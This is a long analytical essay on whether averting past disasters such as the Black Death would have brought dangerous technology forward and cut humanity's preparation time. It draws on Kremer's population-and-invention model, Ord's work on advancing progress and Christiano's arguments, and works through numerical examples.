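# Averting historical disasters and the time left to handle dangerous technology

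## The question and the argument behind it

The Black Death was a plague epidemic that killed tens of millions of people across Asia, Europe and North Africa in the mid-fourteenth century. Had it never happened, those people would have lived longer, and many would have had children. But a world with more people in 1400 might also have invented things sooner, and some inventions could end civilisation. Research on the dangers of technology therefore gives a reason to question what most of us would assume, that history would have been better without the Black Death.

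Without the plague, there would have been more farmers, traders and craftsmen in 1360. They would have produced more, and occasionally one of them would have improved a plough or a pump. Their grandchildren would have built on those improvements. If the lead lasted, the steam engine would have come some years earlier, then the splitting of the atom, and in time the means to build viruses deadlier than any in nature. People would have faced the dangerous inventions sooner, perhaps before they had worked out how to handle them. Economic historians disagree about whether the real plague slowed invention or sped it up, but this sequence is at least possible. It raises the question of whether preventing a plague, a famine or a war could do more harm than good in the long run.

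Set out as an argument, the worry has four premises:

1. Averting the disaster would have brought technology forward.
2. Dangerous technologies would have come forward with the rest.
3. Humanity would then have had less time, or a lower chance of survival.
4. That loss outweighs the lives saved.

If all four are true, averting the disaster would have been worse overall.

The disasters in question are mostly epidemics, wars and famines. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed 1% of the world's population within a decade, and all of them were of these three kinds.

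A counterfactual history describes how events would have gone if one past event had been different, such as if the plague had never happened. Sandberg gives a short example in *Differential Technology Development*. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed the voyages to the New World.

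The third premise also depends on the term "existential catastrophe", which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A virus that killed everyone would qualify, but the Black Death did not, since the survivors rebuilt. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, makes much the same distinction between "endurable" disasters, from which humanity can recover, and "terminal" ones. He counts the Black Death and both world wars as endurable and calls them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because none of them settled the long-term fate of the species. He adds that before the middle of the twentieth century there was probably no significant existential risk that anyone could have done anything about. The four-premise argument is compatible with this last claim, but it gives some reason to doubt that the disasters were mere ripples.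 Nobody in 1350 could have ended humanity, but the number of people alive then may have affected when somebody could.

### What supports each premise

*Flow-through effects of saving a life through the ages on life-years lived* (2018) estimates the tiny effect of one life on the pace of technology. In its example, someone saves a drowning child 10,000 years ago, when roughly seven million people were alive. Conditions were Malthusian, meaning that better technology produced more people instead of richer people, and famine or disease kept reducing the population to what the land could feed. The rescue therefore adds only about 20 years of life. For those 20 years the world has one seven-millionth more people and, after a deduction for land and other inputs that did not grow, perhaps one ten-millionth more output. Twenty years times one ten-millionth is 1/500,000 of a year, so world output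 reaches each later level about a minute sooner. When the population has grown to seven billion, that minute amounts to some 14,000 years of human life, 700 times what the child gained directly.

A plague kills a large share of the population rather than one person in seven million. If it lowered world output by an average of a fifth for a century (figures chosen only for easy arithmetic), the same method would give a delay of 20 years.

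The essay counts the speed-up as a very large benefit. But if everything arrives a minute sooner, weapons do too. The second premise is relevant here, and the classic support for it is a 1955 article by the mathematician John von Neumann, which Clancy (2023) quotes at length in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs", and that secrecy can hold back a military discovery for five years at most. Clancy, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is less sure that this settles the matter. He points out that if artificial intelligence is about to transform society, a lead of several years for the safer technologies could be quite valuable.

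Creating such a lead is called differential technological development. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of changing the pace of everything. Bostrom's example is to push ahead with vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose that governments and philanthropists consider the idea when they decide which research to fund. Sandberg gives a reason to care about the order of inventions, based on Bostrom's conjecture that unless research more or less stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. Sandberg surveyed attempts to ban technologies, from margarine to encryption, and found none that was completely effective. If the conjecture is even roughly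 right, the dangerous inventions will come anyway, and people can influence only when they come and what comes before them.

Someone who averts a plague can't choose what the additional people and their descendants will invent. The second premise therefore looks more plausible for a medieval plague than for a modern research budget, where a funder can choose vaccine research over pathogen research. But it still assumes that nothing about the larger population would have made invention favour safety.

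Clancy's report also contains the closest worked parallel to the third premise, though it doesn't involve a disaster. A philanthropist funds projects that make scientific institutions more effective, and people become healthier and richer. Then it turns out that the grants also brought forward a discovery that lets individuals engineer powerful bioweapons, and at that point, Clancy writes, they "begin to look like a mistake". In a worse version, artificial intelligence develops on its own schedule, outside the institutions that the grants improved, and would eventually have supplied a defence. The grants therefore bring the attack forward without bringing the defence forward too. It is hard to see how a danger would become more lethal by arriving earlier unless some source of protection does not speed up along with everything else.

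*Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, addressed this question. The opening post argued that safe artificial intelligence requires a long series of insights, each building on the last, while many people working in parallel with plenty of computing power can build the unsafe kind. Faster growth would then help the unsafe kind more, and slower growth would leave more time to get the safe kind right. One reader replied that if a slower economy slows all work in the same proportion, it only delays the outcome, whether good or bad.

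Other writers think the effect may be the opposite. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, accepts that delaying superhuman AI gives researchers time to make it safe, and roughly guesses that each year of delay cuts the risk by about one percentage point. But during the delay the world still faces other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, without such an AI to help against them, so the best arrival date depends on which risk is larger. *Existential Risk and Growth* argues more generally, from an economic model, that acceleration may raise the yearly risk for a while but typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, partly because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Ord (2024), in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, argues that the value of speeding up progress is extremely sensitive to how humanity ends, because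 the gain may vanish or turn into a loss if the end comes sooner too.

The remaining step is to weigh the people whom the disaster would have killed, and whatever good they and their descendants did, against the fall in humanity's chance of survival multiplied by the value of the future that survival would bring. Clancy calls the choice about whether to speed up science "a question of magnitudes", and his results depend heavily on the estimates of risk. He took these from a tournament in which 170 people, half of them specialists and half "superforecasters" with good records on short-term questions, forecast the risks of the coming decades. In his model, faster science does more good than harm even if it raises yearly deaths, provided the rise stays below about 0.15% of the population and civilisation survives. But the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction 140 times the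 superforecasters'. In one version of the model, the specialists' figures mean that faster science does more harm than good for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present-day welfare. That threshold is vastly higher with the superforecasters' figures.

These estimates concern biology in this century, and nobody has comparable ones for a fourteenth century without plague. The same reasoning still applies. A very small change in the odds can outweigh a very large number of deaths, but only if the change is real and the future is worth a great deal.

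### When a premise fails, and when it reverses

The argument depends on all four premises. If the population would have reached the limits of its farmland by 1400 anyway, and the inventions would have come when they did, then averting the plague would have saved lives and had no other relevant effect. The same is true if only harmless technologies had come earlier, or if defences had kept pace with weapons. If the loss is real but small, the lives saved outweigh it. In each case, the argument gives no reason to reject the ordinary judgement that fewer deaths are better.

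If each of the argument's four premises had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would hold only about a quarter of the time. The conclusion could still be more likely than that, because a larger population might endanger humanity by some route other than faster invention. The same issue came up in the LessWrong discussion, where a commenter objected to the case for slow growth by putting its whole list of necessary claims at under 1%. A reply warned that anyone can make an event, even a moon landing, look improbable by splitting one path to it into many steps and leaving out the other paths.

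Two of the premises can also be reversed. Wars are the obvious challenge to the first, because governments at war pay for weapons research that they might otherwise postpone. BBC Future's *Why catastrophes can change the course of humanity* (2019) asks what the world would look like had the Second World War and the Holocaust never happened. Without the war, the atomic bomb might have come later. If so, and if later is safer, averting the war would have improved everyone's prospects as well as saving the victims. Reversing the third premise also strengthens the case for averting disasters, because if earlier technology makes humanity safer, a disaster that delays technology harms everyone's prospects as well as its immediate victims.

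Reversing both at once brings the worry back. A war averted might have delayed technology that humanity would have been safer to have early.

| | Earlier technology lowers the chance of survival | Earlier technology raises the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| **Averting the disaster brings technology forward** | Lives saved, survival less likely (the four-premise argument) | Lives saved, survival more likely |
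| **Averting the disaster delays technology** | Lives saved, survival more likely | Lives saved, survival less likely |

### Gains in health, food and income

The premises don't require a disaster. Clancy's philanthropist averts none, and the grants raise the same problem. A vaccine, a better variety of wheat or a rise in wages also leaves more people alive, or gives more of them the schooling and leisure to invent things. If "achieving the gain" replaces "averting the disaster" in the premises, the argument succeeds or fails on the same points. Anyone who accepts it for the Black Death therefore has to consider it for clean water. If it seems absurd there, that is a reason to look for the false premise.

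But the premises may be stronger in some cases than in others. A participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that even someone afraid of new technology should welcome growth in the poorest countries, because those countries contribute almost nothing to research. The essay on the drowning child suggests the opposite over a longer period, because poor people migrate or their countries grow richer, and then they or their descendants add to world output like anyone else.

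### Judging the past and deciding now

Asking whether a history without the plague would have been worse means comparing two outcomes, which is different from asking which option someone should choose given what they can know. An example from Bostrom shows the difference. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people deciding could not rule the disaster out, and decisions have to rest on the best estimate available at the time.

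A town council that closed its gates against the plague in 1348 knew nothing of fission or virology, so it could not be blamed even if its success would have made the world more dangerous six centuries later. Whether anyone may let a disaster happen for the sake of the distant future is a separate moral question. People deciding today know something about the dangers ahead, but they also have more than two options. For example, they can fund both famine relief and vaccine research from the same budget. The opening post on LessWrong did not recommend deliberately slowing the world economy, which the post's defenders in the discussion thought would be mostly ineffective and often risky. It left open whether a well-meaning person should take chances to speed up growth when they arise. Clancy similarly asks whether to put effort into accelerating science or into something else.

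## What it means to shorten humanity's time

According to the third premise, averting the disaster leaves humanity with less time or a lower chance of survival. "Less time" could mean that a dangerous technology arrives on an earlier date, that people have fewer years to prepare for it, or that humanity exists for fewer years in total. A technology can arrive earlier without reducing the time people have to prepare, and having less time to prepare doesn't necessarily mean that humanity ends sooner. Anyone defending the premise therefore has to say which meaning they intend.

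"Preparation time" is the number of years between when useful work on a danger becomes possible and when the danger arrives. During those years people can develop a vaccine, negotiate a treaty or decide not to build something. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) warns that fast development may create extremely powerful tools before society has worked out how best to use them. This worry is about preparation time, so the earlier arrival of the tools isn't enough to justify it.

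### Shift and compression

Suppose scientists recognise a danger in 1950, can start useful work on it at once, and the danger arrives in 2050. They have 100 years to prepare. Now suppose a medieval plague never happened, and the additional people brought every later development forward by six years (the true figure would depend on how much a larger population speeds up invention). Scientists then recognise the danger in 1944 and it arrives in 2044, so they still have 100 years. This is a shift, a change that moves all later developments by the same number of years and leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

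Suppose instead that history stays the same until 1950, but everything after that happens 25% faster. Developments that took 100 years now take 100 ÷ 1.25 = 80 years, so the danger arrives in 2030 and scientists have 80 years to prepare. This is a compression, a speed-up that shortens the gap between two developments.

| History | Danger recognised | Danger arrives | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
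| Original | 1950 | 2050 | 100 years |
| Plague averted, everything six years earlier | 1944 | 2044 | 100 years |
| Pace 25% faster from 1950 | 1950 | 2030 | 80 years |
| Plague averted, but recognition stays in 1950 | 1950 | 2044 | 94 years |

The last row is a mixed case. Perhaps people recognised the danger only because of an unusually deadly natural outbreak in 1950, which would have happened that year whatever the state of technology. Averting the plague then brings the danger forward but not the warning, so people lose six years of preparation.

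Otherwise, a medieval event shortens a modern gap only if it lastingly changes the pace of development. If invention ran faster for a century after 1350 and then returned to its old pace, the result by 1950 would be a shift. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives a reason to think lasting speed-ups are rarer than they look. Farming greatly increased the pace of change, but people began farming independently in at least five parts of the world. It was probably going to happen anyway, so starting it sooner only made its effects arrive earlier. The phonetic alphabet, invented only once, is a better candidate for a lasting speed-up. By the same reasoning, averting the plague would have caused a shift if it merely hastened an industrial revolution that was already on its way.

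Compressing the time available need not leave people less prepared. If the people working on safety also worked 25% faster, they would do 100 years' worth of work in 80. The usefulness of a year also depends on when it falls. In an online discussion of artificial intelligence, one participant asked whether it would be better to have ten years to work on safety, with the relevant kind of system available to study only in the last two, or six years with it available throughout. Another thought that years close to the danger were much more useful than earlier ones. If a late year is worth two early ones, losing an early year and gaining half a late one leaves people no worse off. So 80 years could be better than 100 if enough of them came after people had early versions of the technology to study.

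### Arriving sooner at the same place

If a shift in timing leaves the gaps between events unchanged, it may not matter much in the long run. Paul Christiano (2013) argued in *How useful is “Progress”?* that speeding up progress brings people to the same future sooner.

In a longer essay on progress and prosperity, Christiano starts from the argument, which he often hears, that progress has made life much better so far, so more of it should be very valuable. He accepts that better technology improves the lives of the people who have it and helps them to develop the next technology. He also thinks progress may well be the most important thing for anyone who cares only about the next few generations. But progress can't continue for ever. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if growth continued at 1% of its current rate for 1% of the sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy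 would have to be about 10<sup>140</sup> times as valuable as the whole of modern society. So technology will eventually level off, and people living after that will be about as well off no matter when it happened.

Christiano imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The people of the nineteenth century would be much better off, but afterwards all the same things would happen, including the dangers, only 100 years sooner. Christiano thinks that humanity itself creates nearly all the problems that could permanently change its future, so faster progress brings those problems forward at almost the same rate as the ability to deal with them.

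The exceptions are dangers such as asteroids, whose timing doesn't depend on technological progress. Developing defenses against them a year sooner removes one year of exposure, so by Christiano's reasoning a year's advance reduces the risk of extinction by the amount they contribute in one year. That amount is probably very small. Ord infers from the fossil record that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 1,000 per century, or less than 1 in 100,000 per year. A six-year advance would therefore improve humanity's chances by less than 6 in 100,000.

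In *link blog on effective altruism*, a LessWrong thread about Christiano's blog, a reader objected to his argument, saying that nobody ever chooses between today's world and tomorrow's, so comparing their value doesn't help with any decision. Christiano replied that the comparison isolates one component of a choice, just as one might ask what a 1% larger population is worth although no policy changes only that. He divided an action's effects into a part parallel to progress, which moves the world further along its existing path, and a part orthogonal to progress, which changes the path. He expected the orthogonal part to matter far more.

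The philosopher Nick Beckstead drew a similar distinction in 2013, according to *speeding up development*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. He divided the benefits of efforts to improve the world into proximate benefits (such as a life saved), faster development, and changes of trajectory (including reductions in existential risk). Averting the Black Death could have had all three kinds of effect, because besides saving lives and speeding up inventions, it might have changed the order of those inventions and which societies made them. If Christiano is right, someone worried about the distant future should pay more attention to the order of inventions than to how soon they came.

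### When the end comes too

On Christiano's argument a shift seems unimportant, but Ord thinks its value depends on how humanity ends. The end is exogenous if it comes at a set date regardless of humanity's development, and endogenous if it comes when humanity reaches a certain stage of development, in which case faster development brings it sooner. Ord counts the burning out of the sun, an asteroid impact and a supervolcanic eruption as exogenous. His endogenous examples are nuclear war, exhausted resources, and a civilisation that declines under accumulated bureaucracy or decadence.

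Suppose humanity has five years left, and the value of life in those years, added up over everyone alive, is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. Now suppose a burst of progress moves everything forward by a year, so that people skip the year worth 1 and begin with the year worth 2.

- With an exogenous end, they still have five years. These are worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. The 6 is what the following year would have been worth if humanity had survived to see it.
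- With an endogenous end, humanity still ends after the year worth 5, which now comes a year sooner. The four remaining years are worth 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14.

Ord derives the general result by dividing the future into pieces. Let A be the value of the skipped period, B the value of the years that both histories contain, and C the value of the additional period at the end. The original future is worth A + B. With an exogenous end, the advanced future is worth B + C, so the change is C − A. With an endogenous end, it is worth only B, so the change is −A. In the example, A is 1 and C is 6, which gives a gain of 5 or a loss of 1. The change doesn't depend on how the values rise and fall in between.

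People live through the same stages sooner, but they lose one good year and nothing replaces it. The loss can be surprising, because at each date until the end they are better off than they would have been. Ord thinks economists have overlooked it because they usually model a future that never ends, in which another, better year always replaces the one skipped.

Ord doesn't conclude that progress is bad. He says he can't tell which kind of end is more likely, and he points out that a shift could gain more than it could lose. If humanity's final years are ten times as good as present ones, a shift breaks even at a 10% chance that the end is exogenous. In the five-year example the threshold is one in six, because the year gained is worth six times the year skipped.

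In the model, a lasting compression can also do far more harm than a shift. If everything happens 25% faster forever and the end is endogenous, humanity passes through every stage in four-fifths of the time, so the total value of the five-year history falls from 15 to 12. With an exogenous end, the same speed-up would raise the total to a little over 18. If the future would otherwise last a million years and its end is endogenous, a six-year shift shortens it by six years, while a 25% compression shortens it by 200,000.

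Ord estimates that, if humanity could otherwise expect a million years, advancing progress by one year is roughly as important as raising the chance of surviving the near future by one in a million. By the same reasoning, losing six years as good as the average future year is about as bad as lowering that chance by six in a million. The protection from asteroids described earlier could be worth up to ten times as much, if six more years of development provided it. The loss of six years alone is therefore weak support for the third premise. Averting a medieval disaster would matter much more if it changed whether people survived a dangerous technology.

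### A disaster in the same model

Ord treats a delay as an advancement in reverse and fills the gap with extra time at the current level, but a disaster fills it with worse years. Suppose a plague strikes a society in a year worth 3. The next year is worth only 1, and conditions then improve until humanity ends after a year worth 5. The table compares this history with two in which the plague never happens.

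| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total | Average per year lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plague happens | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 18 | 3 |
| Plague averted, endogenous end | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | – | – | 12 | 4 |
| Plague averted, exogenous end | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 33 | 5.5 |

Averting the plague nearly doubles the total if the end is exogenous, but lowers it by 6 if the end is endogenous. That 6 is the value of the three years people spent on the plague and the recovery. So in the endogenous case, the plague made history better by this measure, although nobody gained from it until year 4.

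This odd result depends on humanity ending at the same stage of development whatever happens before then. If the chance of an exogenous end is above two in seven, or about 29%, averting the plague has the higher expected total. The plague might also change the stage at which humanity ends. If it damaged institutions so badly that the survivors reached only the second year worth 3, their history would be worth 9, less than the 12 without a plague.

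The result also depends on adding up value over time. Someone who cares about the average year lived could reject it, because that average is 4 without the plague and 3 with it. But someone who cared only about that average would also prefer a history of 3, 4 and 5 to one that continued with another year worth 3, even though everyone in the additional year has a life worth living. If the three empty years count as zero, however, the average without the plague falls to 2. Ord counts empty years this way, up to the original end date, when he claims that an endogenous end makes the advanced future worse both in total and on average.

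One could also dispute the calculation's assumption that even a plague year contains more good than bad. If the suffering of the sick and bereaved made that year worth less than −5, averting the plague would give the higher total even with an endogenous end. Some people also think that the loss of good years doesn't fully account for how bad a death is, which would make the plague year's value even lower. Ord limits his framework to questions of value, so it can't settle whether people have duties to prevent deaths regardless of the total.

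The benefit comes from the extra time, not from the plague itself. If people had stayed at the level worth 3 for three more years, the history would have been 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 21, so a peaceful delay is better than a disaster that causes the same delay. A quick recovery would also remove most of the supposed advantage. If the survivors went straight from 1 to 4, the total with the plague would be 13, only 1 more than without it. Under the original assumptions, however, a second, identical plague would also count as an improvement, since it would raise the total from 18 to 24. Many readers will take that as a reason to doubt the assumptions, and the fixed stage is the easiest to doubt. A society that has gone through two plagues may be better or worse at handling dangerous technology than one that has gone through none.

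### Objections to Ord

When Ord posted his essay on an online forum, one of the readers who challenged it pointed out that skipping a year is a loss only if the year is good. If the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives, and progress will eventually end factory farming, then skipping a year of the present is an improvement, even if it means humanity ends a year sooner. Ord agreed that this could be correct, but said it was very different from the usual case for progress, whose supporters tend to think that life is already good.

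Another reader doubted that a society can stop advancing without declining, and thought decline would leave it more exposed to natural disasters and to its own weapons. Ord discusses a similar argument in a note to the essay. He finds it plausible that steady growth of 3–5% a year keeps the world stable, but then faster growth would be good when the rate is 2% and possibly bad when it is already 5%. Even if the argument is right, progress might still bring humanity's end closer, and people would have to accept this because collapse would be worse.

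Another objection was that nobody can advance science, institutions and morals all at once, so the only real choice is which kinds of progress to encourage. Ord replied that his result matters for that choice too. If advancing everything is harmful while advancing some parts is good, then advancing the other parts is probably worse than advancing everything. The objection also gives a reason to doubt that averting a plague would speed up all kinds of progress equally, since a larger population might improve farming and weaponry sooner without improving governments at the same rate.

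The longest exchange was about whether the effects of any event last long enough to matter. One reader argued that they fade to almost nothing within a few centuries at most. He gave the example of the Black Death, which killed about half of Europe's population, and asked whether the world would be meaningfully worse for it a thousand years later. He also objected that Ord's model contained no empirical data.

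Another participant answered that the argument doesn't need a smooth or predictable future. Suppose that progress moves up and down at random, and that the chance of extinction in any year depends only on the level humanity has reached. The expected value of the future from today's level is then

W + P × F

where W is the value people can expect before they first reach some higher level, P is their chance of ever reaching it, and F is the value they can expect from then on. If they jump straight to the higher level, the future is worth F. When P is 1, the jump simply loses W, just as in Ord's model. The participant added a correction, though: if people might go extinct before reaching the higher level, the jump also spares them that risk. It is then worthwhile whenever (1 − P) × F is greater than W. If F is worth a million years like the present and W is worth six, a chance of failure above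 six in a million is enough. Ord allows for the same exception when he notes that an advancement could be good, even with an endogenous end, if it skipped the risk in the period it removed.

The first reader was not persuaded, and objected that real events don't produce sudden jumps. The reply was that moving faster through the same levels loses less time than jumping over them, but still loses some. This answers the objection about jumps but not the one about data, because it assumes that the event had a lasting effect on humanity's level of development.

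Ord answered that he was describing a case in which everything moves forward together, and that the world would then have no reason to return to its old schedule. The quality of life in the year 3000 depends mainly on what people have developed by then. But he said he would be surprised if ordinary health programmes had a significant permanent effect of this kind. He expected an effect to last longer if it reached many parts of society, or if it advanced the frontier of knowledge, technology or institutions instead of helping some people catch up with others. A plague that kills half a continent's people affects every part of society at once, so averting one is more likely to cause a lasting shift than a modern health programme is. Averting the plague would still have to bring new discoveries forward, and a larger population doing the same work with the same tools would not be enough.

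## How lives saved in the past bring technology forward

A larger population can make more discoveries because using an idea doesn't use it up. When one farmer finds a better way to plough, every other farmer can copy her, whereas a loaf of bread is gone once someone eats it. Economists call ideas "nonrival" for this reason. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people or a million will use it. So if twice as many people have twice as many ideas, each of them can use twice as many.

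Under Malthusian conditions, better technology also leads to more people. A better plough produces more food, so more children survive, and some of them grow up to have ideas of their own.

### Kremer's model

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this loop into a short mathematical model. It begins with the world's output:

Y = A × p<sup>α</sup> × T<sup>1−α</sup>

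Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population and T is land. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to more workers, and Kremer takes it to be about two-thirds. Land is fixed, so doubling the population raises output by only about 59%, and each person has less than before.

Kremer then assumes that population rises whenever income per person is above a certain level, ȳ, and falls whenever it is below. Population therefore settles where income per person equals ȳ. With the amount of land set to 1, this gives:

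p = (A ÷ ȳ)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

If α is two-thirds, the exponent is 3. A 10% improvement in technology then supports 33% more people, none of them any richer.

Finally, he assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something, however many other people there are. If g is research productivity per person, technology grows at a yearly rate of g × p. Combining the three assumptions gives:

growth rate of population = g × p ÷ (1 − α)

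So a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate and adds four times as many people each year. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) therefore restates the result as growth proportional to the square of population.

Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population going back a million years. Population grew by about 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, 0.073% a year from then until 1600, and about 2% a year in the 1960s. On average, annual growth was roughly half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The early figures are rough, but he found a similar pattern in three other sets of estimates.

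The pattern ended in the late twentieth century, as people with higher incomes had fewer children. If it had continued, the population would have become infinite within a finite time. Kremer mentions three electrical engineers who extrapolated the curve in 1960 and, presumably as a joke, predicted that this would happen on Friday 13 November 2026.

### Five regions that lost contact

Population and technology could both have sped up over thousands of years without one causing the other. Kremer therefore also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC the polar ice caps melted, and the rising sea covered the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. From then until about 1500, people in each region relied almost entirely on their own inventions. If the regions started with similar technology and population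 density, the larger ones had more people, so the model predicts faster progress there.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set g) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | – |

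In 1500, the regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, but they had boomerangs and stone tools with handles, which Tasmanians lacked. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates that if technology were independent of initial population, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be only 1 in 24. Including Flinders Island makes it 1 in 120.

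Those odds are stronger evidence against luck than against other causes. For example, a larger region has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order regardless of the number of inventors. The model also predicts less than a sixth of the actual population density in the Americas. Kremer can raise the prediction to about 0.2 people per square kilometre by assuming a larger starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, but that is still too low.

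Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools, so a small population may invent techniques slowly and also forget some it already has. A disaster in a small, isolated society could therefore set its technology back further than the model implies. Kremer doubts that this effect matters much for the world as a whole.

### From one child to a whole region

In *Flow-through effects of saving a life through the ages on life-years lived*, Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to a single life, estimating that saving a child from drowning 10,000 years ago brings later developments forward by about a minute. He assumed 20 additional years of life for the child as a rough compromise. The child needs food that others might have eaten, so the addition to the population could last anywhere from a fraction of a lifetime to a couple of lifetimes, depending on how often famine strikes. Eventually the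 population returns to what the land can feed. But if the additional work has improved technology very slightly, the land can feed very slightly more people, so the gain outlasts the initial addition to the population.

The years of life gained by today are 700 times the child's own 20, because the population has grown a thousandfold since then and 30% is deducted for land and other inputs. The multiple is smaller for later periods. In 1300, when there were about 360 million people, each additional year of life would have led to about 14 more by the time the population reached seven billion. The multiple could be far higher for a small group with plenty of empty land. Shulman suggests that saving one of the first people to settle the Americas may have added over 100,000 times as many years of life as that person lived, because their descendants could multiply for generations without running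 short of food.

Shulman stops counting at the present day, so the gain is an extra minute at today's population. Ord's analysis implies that this gain eventually disappears if humanity also ends a minute sooner.

A disaster removes many lives at once. The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate for any real plague. Suppose a disaster kills 40% of a region's people, and the population then recovers steadily over 150 years. The shortfall begins at 40% and ends at zero, so it averages 20%. If invention is proportional to population, the region loses

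0.4 × 150 ÷ 2 = 30 years

of its inventive effort. If the region supplies a fifth of the world's invention, the world loses 30 ÷ 5 = 6 years of effort, and its technology falls about six years behind. A fifth is a reasonable share for medieval Europe if invention followed population, since Kremer's tables put 79 million of the world's 360 million people there in 1300. If the recovery took half as long, the delay would be three years.

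The delay stays at six years after the region has recovered because, in Kremer's equations, how fast the world develops depends only on its technology and population, not on the date. If the world with the disaster has the same technology and population in 1506 as the other world had in 1500, then in 2006 it will be where the other world was in 2000. All later development shifts by the same six years, so preparation time doesn't change.

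The gap in output does widen, however, as growth speeds up. A six-year lead means 0.6% more output when output grows by 0.1% a year, and 19% more when it grows by 3% a year. Shulman's follow-up essay, *Flow through effects of innovation* (2018), makes the same point about a single improvement. A 0.1% gain in productivity 10,000 years ago could do as much for today's economy as a 3% gain ten years ago, because each equaled about a year of growth at the time.

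### Would more people have invented more?

Kremer's long-run evidence concerns populations that grew because their technology improved. In his model, their income per person stayed about the same, so each person remained as likely to invent something. Averting a plague instead adds people without improving their technology. More people share the same land, so each is poorer than the plague's survivors would have been. If poorer people have less schooling or less time to experiment, the larger population might not invent more.

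Kremer allows for this by letting each person's chance of inventing something rise with income. In his model, a disaster that kills 40% of the population raises the survivors' income by about 19%, if land accounts for a third of output. Applying his formula to the toy disaster gives these results:

| Each person's chance of inventing rises in proportion to | Region's inventive output just after the disaster | Effect on world technology |
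|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it stays the same) | Down 40% | 6 years later |
| Income | Down 29% | 4.2 years later |
| The square of income | Down 16% | 2.2 years later |
| The cube of income | Unchanged | None |
| The fourth power of income | Up 19% | 2.5 years sooner |

For the disaster to speed up invention, a 19% rise in income would have to make each survivor at least 67% more inventive. Kremer considers a third a generous estimate of land's share, and a smaller share would make this even harder. In a version of the model that includes capital such as tools and buildings, invention would have to rise faster than the seventh power of income. So the first premise can hold even if income has a fairly strong effect on invention, although the delay may be much shorter than six years. Wages and invention after real plagues are a separate question, because the Black Death appears in Kremer's data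 only as a temporary fall in population.

How a society treats its inventors may also matter more than its population. Jones (2000), in *Was Industrial Revolution Inevitable*, modeled the same loop between people and ideas, but concluded that the most important single factor in the move to modern growth was arguably the rising share of output that went to inventors. In his simulated economy, people produce about 110,000 times as many new ideas a year in the twentieth century as in 25,000 BC. A larger population accounts for a factor of 108, the help that earlier discoveries give to later ones for a factor of 4, and better rewards for inventors for a factor of 245. If a disaster changed property rights or craftsmen's bargaining power, that change could easily have mattered more than the temporary loss of people. Kremer likewise accepts that over short periods, differences in institutions may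 affect invention more than population does.

*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018) criticises growth models of this kind for leaving the link between investment in knowledge and new technology "vague or unspecified". In Kremer's model, g measures how productive people are at research, but the model doesn't describe how they invent things. Such a model can fit thousands of years of population growth and still be wrong about the century after a plague.

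### Who was saved, and where

The toy model treats everyone as an average contributor to invention. *Flow through effects of innovation* estimates that one additional innovator in ancient times would have done about a thousand times as much for long-run growth as a randomly chosen child who survived. Shulman gets this figure by guessing that an innovator today contributes ten times as much as the average person, and that this ratio was a hundred times higher in the ancient world because so few people worked on innovation. Perhaps 1/50,000 of output went to anything like research then, compared with about 1/50 today.

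So the delay depends heavily on whom the disaster kills and who replaces them. Suppose most inventions come from craftsmen in towns, and migrants from the countryside take over the empty workshops and learn the trades within 30 years. The loss is then 0.4 × 30 ÷ 2 = 6 years of the region's effort, and the world's delay falls from 6 years to 1.2, even if the countryside takes 150 years to recover. If the disaster instead stops masters from passing their skills on to apprentices, invention may take longer to recover than population does. Most of the people saved by averting a plague would not have invented anything, but some would have grown the food that let others specialise.

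The delay also depends on where the inventions would have spread. Once ideas can spread, even slowly, a country's technology depends on everyone who contributes to the shared stock of ideas. Kremer points out that Belgians, for example, did not become rich by inventing most of what they use. Ancient Britain fell behind after the sea cut it off from the rest of Europe around 5500 BC, but immigrants made up for centuries of missing local invention by bringing farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC.

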